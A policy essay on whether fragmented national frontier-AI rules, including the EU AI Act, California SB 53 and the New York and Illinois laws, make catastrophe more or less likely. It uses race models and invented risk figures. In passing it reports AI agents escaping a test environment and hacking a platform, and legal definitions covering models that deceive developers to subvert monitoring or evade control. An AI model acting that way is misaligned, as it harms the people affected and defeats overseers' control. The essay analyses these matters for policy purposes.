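# Do Fragmented National AI Rules Make Frontier AI Safer or More Dangerous?

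## Which rules reach frontier AI developers in late 2026

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. The European Union's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. South Korea and China have their own rules, while the United Kingdom and the US federal government rely on voluntary testing. No authority stands above all these governments, and their rules, usually called a patchwork, differ in which models they cover, what they require and when they take effect.

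People who share the same worry about AI disagree on whether fragmented national rules make frontier AI safer or more dangerous. Some hold that uneven rules leave gaps that companies can exploit and divert scarce safety staff to paperwork. Others reply that several independent regulators will catch what a single one misses, and that a mistake in a single rule would apply everywhere. A third group wants a minimum that all countries share, with each free to add more. When Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) said it adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Another law firm's alert from the same month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. Both descriptions are fair, since the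 three laws share most of their wording but require a company to file with three different offices.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so most laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a proxy. The two main thresholds are 10^25 operations and 10^26, which is ten times as many. Frontier risk is the chance of catastrophic harm from these models, for instance through mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities and behavior, especially its dangerous capabilities.

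The debate over fragmentation also uses terms mostly from economics and trade law. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies while the activity stays much the same. Forum shopping means doing this by choosing which country or regulator will oversee the company. A race to the bottom occurs when governments loosen their rules one after another to attract or keep such companies. The Brussels effect, law professor Anu Bradford's term for the opposite tendency, occurs when firms apply a large market's strict rule everywhere because one global version is cheaper than several.

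### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which dates from June 2024, sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk". The broad definition accompanying the Act's *Article 55* covers any risk specific to the most powerful general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

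A model enters the upper tier when its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. Providers in this tier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

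The Act states these duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code's most contested commitment requires signatories to use third-party evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Companies objected that the Act contains no such duty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

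The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. Acting through its AI Office, it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

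So far the AI Office has moved cautiously. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. A proposed delay to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

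### Three American states, nearly one text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Transparency is the right word for it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its target is "catastrophic risk", which has an exact definition: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the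 following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

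Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, which mitigations they apply, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect the trained parameters of unreleased models. The framework must cover the use of models inside the company as well. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that internal use.

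SB 53 lets each company choose the thresholds and mitigations in its safety framework rather than setting a safety standard. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The statute doesn't let any official delay or block a release. Its penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a startup that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have reporting duties but would face no fine under that clause for neglecting them.

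New York has weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act since the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announcing an agreement to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

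The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, but keeps a shorter deadline for incident reports. It also creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Unlike California's law, it does not protect whistleblowers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

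Illinois adopted the same core requirements and added annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and have a published framework from 1 January 2028. From then they must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may impose security rules such as on-site review and limits on note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The fines match New York's.

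The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, and examines its internal controls. Assessing how dangerous the model is remains up to the developer and any outside testers it chooses. A company that fully follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

### Voluntary testing and the Asian rules

The US federal government has no frontier AI statute, and the Trump administration has spent much of its effort trying to displace the state laws. Its attitude to safety testing shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026, reports that the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable systems before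 release. The executive order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government access to models before releasing them but can legally decline. In the same period, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

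The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Operators of systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet some further criteria must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life and run a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

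China's main instrument, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, is older than all of these and has applied since 15 August 2023. It uses no computing threshold. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Much of that review concerns the political and social content of outputs, which has little to do with frontier risk, but it is a check before release, which the American state laws don't require.

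| Regime | Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notify, evaluate, assess and mitigate risk, report incidents, secure the model | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
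| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | More than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement; no whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
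| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US executive order | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary | Give the government access to models before release | June 2026 | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of very large AI systems that affect Korean users or markets | 10^26 operations, with further criteria | Assess and mitigate risk, monitor and handle safety incidents | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |
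| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | None based on computation | Security assessment, algorithm registration | 15 August 2023 | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| UK, AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to testing | Voluntary | Give the Institute access to models | November 2023 | None |

### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

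CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (including California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024), the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments that 20 AI companies signed in May 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that under all nine, a developer should adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. Nearly all add security measures against theft or unauthorized access, and most protect whistleblowers.

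The laws differ in scope. Those now in force place duties on developers, while SB 1047 would also have placed them on companies that rent out computing power. The EU's upper tier starts at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models on its own authority. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The states' lists of risks cover weapons, autonomous crime and cyberattacks, and loss of control, and the EU's list adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. The states count only harms above their thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, while a "serious incident" in the EU can be a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights.

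CSIS illustrates the effect of the computing thresholds with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation went into notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. All of these would fall in the EU's upper tier, and the first three would also fall under the state laws. These are outside estimates, and a developer's own total could be higher because the state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even if the estimates were considerably off, the EU tier would still cover many more models.

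CSIS doubts that the agreement among the frameworks comes from a Brussels effect. The 10^26 threshold dates to Biden's 2023 executive order, and CSIS says the frameworks developed together, with the same few companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part in each. Bengio, for example, publicly supported SB 1047 and began work on the EU Code shortly after that bill was vetoed.

That history also limits how much the agreement does for safety. California's legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law made an existing industry practice compulsory and enforceable. Most stricter proposals were dropped. Drafts of both the California and New York laws required third-party evaluation, but the final versions did not, and no later state bill revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.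 CSIS calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator. It also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The agreement is not global either, since the comparison leaves out China's rules and South Korea's statute.

### Gap, duplication and conflict

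Fragmentation can do three different things to a developer, with different consequences for risk.

One gap between EU and US state rules affects the fifteen or so models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU requires their providers to evaluate them and assess their risks, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover them. The gap matters less if the company sells in Europe, because the EU evaluation also informs the American release. A company that stays out of Europe can release such a model to Americans without any frontier law applying to it.

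IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market and excludes models in research or development before that point. A model that a developer keeps for its own use can therefore fall outside the European rules, while all three state laws require large developers to manage and report the risks of internal deployment.

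The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are a clear example of duplication, where several jurisdictions require the same thing. Once all three state laws are in operation, a large developer will send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the Emergency Management Agency in Illinois. The laws partly address duplication. Each lets a developer satisfy at least its incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state has designated one. Illinois goes furthest and would accept a federal regime in place of its whole act, provided that regime also required independent audits. But these clauses recognize only federal rules. None of the three laws accepts a filing made in another state or to the EU, and New York and Illinois both state that their duties apply in addition to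 those of any other law.

Two rules conflict only when obeying one means breaking the other. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York allows 72 hours, but a company that reports to both within 72 hours complies with both. Conflicts are rarer than mere differences, and the most likely ones are between countries. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Seven weeks later, the EU AI Office gained the power to request access to models for evaluation. If it requested access to one of those models while such a directive was in force, the developer could not lawfully satisfy both governments. California's SB 53 gives way to federal law and federal contracts where they conflict with it, but no similar clause covers conflicts between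 US and EU rules.

### Market-access rules and location rules

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on what triggers the rule. A market-access rule applies to any company that sells in a territory, wherever the company is based. The EU Act, for example, imposes duties on any provider that places a model on the EU market. A provider can avoid them only by giving up European customers, not by moving an office or a data center. South Korea's Act works in much the same way, since it covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

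A location rule applies only to what happens inside a territory, such as training a model there. A pure example would be a law that covered only training runs in data centers within a state. A developer could avoid it by training the model elsewhere and selling it to the same people.

New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a company that either offers a model to New Yorkers or builds one in New York. Illinois uses nearly the same words for its disclosure statement. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) attributes this clause to California too, but California's SB 53 contains no such wording. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without reference to California, so courts would have to settle how far the law reaches outside the state if anyone contests it.

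The distinction between market-access rules and location rules matters most for models that a company never releases. A market-access rule does not apply until someone offers the model in the territory. A location rule can cover a model used only inside its developer's offices, but the developer can move those offices.

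## The case that fragmented rules raise the risk

Frontier AI laws stop at national borders, but the harm from a large cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would cross them. If one country lets a developer build a dangerous model, people in all other countries bear part of the risk, and their governments can do little about it. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews research on general-purpose AI with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organizations. It lists several problems that are harder to solve without strong international coordination, including cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, governments' uneven capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards, which can make safety measures less effective. The report does not recommend a common rule,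 and the same passage lists less sovereignty, less experimentation and slow negotiations as drawbacks of coordination.

### Fear of catastrophe and fear of cost

Some opponents of fragmented rules worry that they could lead to catastrophe. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who landed their cargo further along the coast to escape a king's tax. A developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work to a laxer country, which makes avoiding safety rules a competitive advantage. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes mutual recognition, in which one regulator accepts another's tests or approvals, and "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model.

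The London think tank Chatham House worries more about sudden changes in national policy. Its article *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the US government for imposing controls on two models and lifting them within three weeks. The article argues that shared risks require at least minimal global governance, such as monitoring, information-sharing and emergency channels between governments.

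Others mainly want cheaper compliance and faster innovation. Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that the development of frontier models is a matter for the federal government alone, because laboratories cannot afford 50 different training runs for 50 states. He cites AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for national action, but most of the testimony concerns technological progress and the Constitution. The worry about training runs does not fit the laws that followed, since California, New York and Illinois let each company choose its own safety measures. Frazier also says that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to step in. That position is hard to defend on safety grounds, because it would leave American developers with no binding frontier rule until Congress passed one.

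Cheaper compliance lowers frontier risk only if companies put the money or staff time they save into safety. Compliance costs therefore support the claim that fragmented rules raise the risk only where they affect the people who do safety work.

### The least regulated developer

The central argument is that strict rules in one country make it more expensive to build a dangerous model there, but developers can move abroad, and those already abroad can carry on as before. Their models can then cause harm anywhere, including in the strict country.

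The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped provide them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Hirshleifer pointed out that for some of these goods, the amount available to everyone equals the smallest individual contribution. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to countries. One of Barrett's examples is defense against bioterrorism, because a pathogen released in any country endangers all the others. Each country gains only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention and cannot count on the others to stop an attack. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

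Here is how this might work for AI, using invented numbers. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a fifth has a 10 percent chance, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5 percent.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Yearly risk of each of the four | Yearly risk of the fifth | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
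|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1% | 10% | 13.5% |
| A rule halves the four small risks | 0.5% | 10% | 11.8% |
| A rule halves only the large risk | 1% | 5% | 8.7% |
| A rule halves the four small risks, but the fifth developer becomes more dangerous | 0.5% | 12% | 13.7% |

Halving the riskiest developer's risk would reduce the total risk far more than halving the risks of the other four. Even a rule that eliminated the risk from those four would leave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, all of it from the riskiest developer.

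Small risks roughly add up, as pollution does, so the careful developers in the example still affect the total risk, and it is not a pure weakest-link case. Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to contributing enough to a weakest-link good than to one where contributions add up, because anyone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers its level for everyone, including themselves. Where contributions add up, it is easier to leave the work to others. So anyone who treats frontier safety as a pure weakest-link problem should also expect governments to cooperate more readily.

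A rule covering only four of the five developers still cuts the total risk from 13.5 to 11.8 percent. The reduction would be much larger if the developers' risks were equal. With five developers at 3 percent each, halving four of the risks would cut the total from about 14.1 to 8.7 percent. An enforceable rule can therefore be well worth having even if its coverage is incomplete.

Strict rules may push dangerous work toward developers they don't cover. Barrett describes this effect, called leakage, in pollution control. When some countries cut emissions, their industry's costs rise, production shifts abroad, and other countries emit more. The last row of the table shows the equivalent for AI. If customers, researchers or investors move to the fifth developer and its risk rises to 12 percent, the world ends up slightly worse off than with no rule. This happens only if the fifth developer adds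 more risk than the other four shed. A smaller increase would reduce the rule's benefit without canceling it.

### Governments and developers in a race

Leakage can also start a race to the bottom among governments that fear losing their developers or falling behind a rival country. They all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

The best-known formal model of such a race concerns developers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1,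 where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(e × n), where the gain and the loss balance, or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

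In the model, μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five teams face a 60 percent chance of disaster. However, extra teams lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

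This model doesn't include governments, so it supports the argument about fragmentation indirectly, by showing why each team cuts safety even though all would prefer a safer race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could let teams avoid this outcome.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the speed and risk of a similar race among three laboratories, from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. When only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.

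Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real danger. The common rule in the model also limits speed, which no American or European frontier law does, so harmonizing the existing laws would spare companies some filings but would not produce the effect Gan calculates.

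Experimental evidence on developers' motives points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race based their choices on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment does not show how a company with lawyers, investors and regulators would behave.

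There is less evidence that governments loosen frontier rules to compete with one another. Chatham House notes that the US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. The administration fears losing the US lead over China, but domestic lobbying may explain the change just as well.

### Safety staff and paperwork

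Overlapping duties can also increase risk if the same few specialists have to meet all of them. When a model does something dangerous, the people who understand the problem are usually the ones who can fix it. If several governments require different reports on different schedules, those people may spend the first days writing reports instead of fixing the problem.

Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini, who run a tracker of digital regulation called the Digital Policy Alert, compared 11 national AI rulebooks and found that they differ in detail even where they share the same objective. Deadlines, contents and recipients of incident notices all vary, and firms must also file the notices that cybersecurity and data protection laws already require. Fritz and Giardini expect firms to spend considerable resources on notices before they turn to mitigation. They want rules that work together rather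 than a universal rulebook.

Hodan Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, extends the complaint to the American states in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*. Omaar points to New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, its demand that companies disclose owners with a stake of 5 percent or more, and the fees that pay for its new office. Omaar concludes that duplication moves money from safety research to administration and weakens safety.

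Only part of this list supports that conclusion. Lawyers and accountants can handle ownership statements and fees without taking anyone away from testing a model. Incident reports support it better, although a report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Omaar also argues that each state fixes a provisional judgment in law, but New York, at least, has already amended its act.

The industry version of the argument is broader. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, writes in CyberScoop's *AI doesn't care if it's in California or Texas. It just runs* that teams spend more time tracking state requirements than building the controls that matter most. He wants a single federal framework. Most of the roughly 100 state measures he counts for 2025 have nothing to do with frontier models, and the small companies he worries about do not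 train them. His argument applies to a large frontier developer only if the developer cannot hire enough people for both jobs. Neither Omaar nor Kirkwood gives figures for hours lost at such a company.

### Warnings that stop at the border

Fragmented rules can also hide a danger from people who need to know about it. If an evaluator in one country discovers that a model can help make a weapon, secrecy rules or export controls may keep the result from regulators elsewhere, who would then go on treating the model as safe. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes' access to American models, as the June 2026 controls on Mythos did, weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis.

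Competition makes the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

But sharing information can also be dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Safety warnings often reveal capabilities too. If a test shows that a model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities, competitors also learn how good the model is. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest for confidential exchanges between governments' testing bodies, and weaker for publication.

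### Movement, capability and a strict common rule

The argument that fragmentation raises risk holds only if dangerous work moves to places with weaker rules or is already there. Marwala gives no example of an AI developer that has moved to escape a safety rule. Relocating does not free a developer from market-access rules, so the argument applies best to rules based on where a developer is located and to models that a company keeps for internal use.

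For fragmented rules to raise the risk, the country with lax rules must also host a developer capable of causing a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all. But a project can have that aim without being near the frontier. Bengio and colleagues report that the United States produced 64.5 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2024 and China 24.2 percent. For now, weak rules in those two countries matter far more than weak rules in a small state that might offer itself as a haven.

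Finally, the common rule would have to be strict. In the invented example, most of the benefit came from halving the risk from the riskiest developer, so a uniform rule that left that developer alone would achieve little. American proposals for one national rule vary widely on this point. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of frontier laboratories twice a year, more often than Illinois will. But a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan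 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September Congress looked unlikely to pass any serious AI law before the November elections, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast laboratories work, and finds that it leaves the speed of the modeled race unchanged. California can already penalize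 a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so replacing the state laws with the accord would give the country a single but weaker rule.

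## The case that a patchwork lowers the risk

Defenders of the patchwork worry that a single rule might be weak, and they think several governments are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Few people argue in full that a patchwork lowers the risk, and the best-known supporters of this view are not mainly writing about catastrophe. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls fragmentation "not a failure" but a reality that companies must learn to navigate. The article is about how banks, hospitals and city governments adopt AI, so it covers little about whether frontier models become safer.

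*AI Regulation*, a 2025 paper from the Stimson Center think tank, argues against waiting for one comprehensive federal law. It gives two reasons: AI takes too many forms for a single law, and experts disagree bitterly about which dangers are real. The first reason matters less for frontier laws, which cover only one kind of model and a handful of companies. The second applies well, since a single law would have to settle a dispute that experts have not settled.

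CSIS comes closest to the subject because it treats the US states as test beds for frontier AI rules specifically. But it wants the results to inform a federal law, so it defends the patchwork as a temporary stage.

### Trial and error among rules

Nobody yet knows which safety rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. A patchwork eases the dilemma if governments try different rules at the same time, watch what companies do under each, and copy what works. A bad rule then does its damage in one place, and an alternative is already in use elsewhere.

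States have already tried ideas that, according to CSIS, the EU's negotiators never considered, such as the shutdown duties and the obligations on computing providers in California's SB 1047. State ideas have also reached federal proposals. Virginia and Connecticut enacted schemes for independent organizations to verify AI systems, and Obernolte and Trahan put a version in their federal draft.

The clearest case of learning from failure began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

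In November the state published recommendations for much stricter rules, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

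California thus went from a visible failure to a detailed proposal in four months, but the proposal still had to become law. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. The state can act faster only through a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers.

Comparing rules is also harder than it would be in a true experiment. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and California and New York will not, but the same few companies fall under all three laws, so there will be no group of unaudited developers for comparison. Regulators could learn whether audits uncover problems, but not how the same companies would have behaved without audits.

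### Insurance against one government's failure

A government's regulation can fail because officials come to serve the companies they oversee, because the government misjudges the danger, or because newly elected leaders repeal the rule. If only one rule exists, any of these failures removes the whole protection.

The United States has had a small test of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. By the summer of 2026, three states had written the same threshold into their laws, with duties that go further than notification. The administration has tried to remove those laws too. According to CSIS, a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states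 with "onerous" ones.

The value of such insurance depends on whether the rules fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common rule has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop a dangerous release, while three separate regimes each have a 30 percent chance. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so together they are more likely to stop the release than the common rule.

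The three regimes could share a flaw, such as a definition that one legislature copied from another. If that flaw has a 10 percent chance of defeating all three, and each regime still fails 30 percent of the time overall, all three fail together about 11 percent of the time. If that chance is 20 percent, they fail together about 20 percent of the time, and the patchwork provides no insurance.

CSIS finds that American state AI bills grew more alike as they advanced, and suggests that the final version of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California had weakened that version after lobbying by the technology industry. So pressure on one legislature can weaken the rules in several states. The European Union provides a better safeguard, since it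 uses a lower threshold and a broader list of harms, and its regulator can act against a model directly.

Even an effective regime may protect only its own market. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, Americans could keep using it, and an attack carried out with it could still reach Europe. Other countries benefit only if the company changes the model itself or shares what it has learned.

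### Strict rules in large markets

That can happen through the Brussels effect, which would carry safeguards added for a strict market to people in countries with weak rules.

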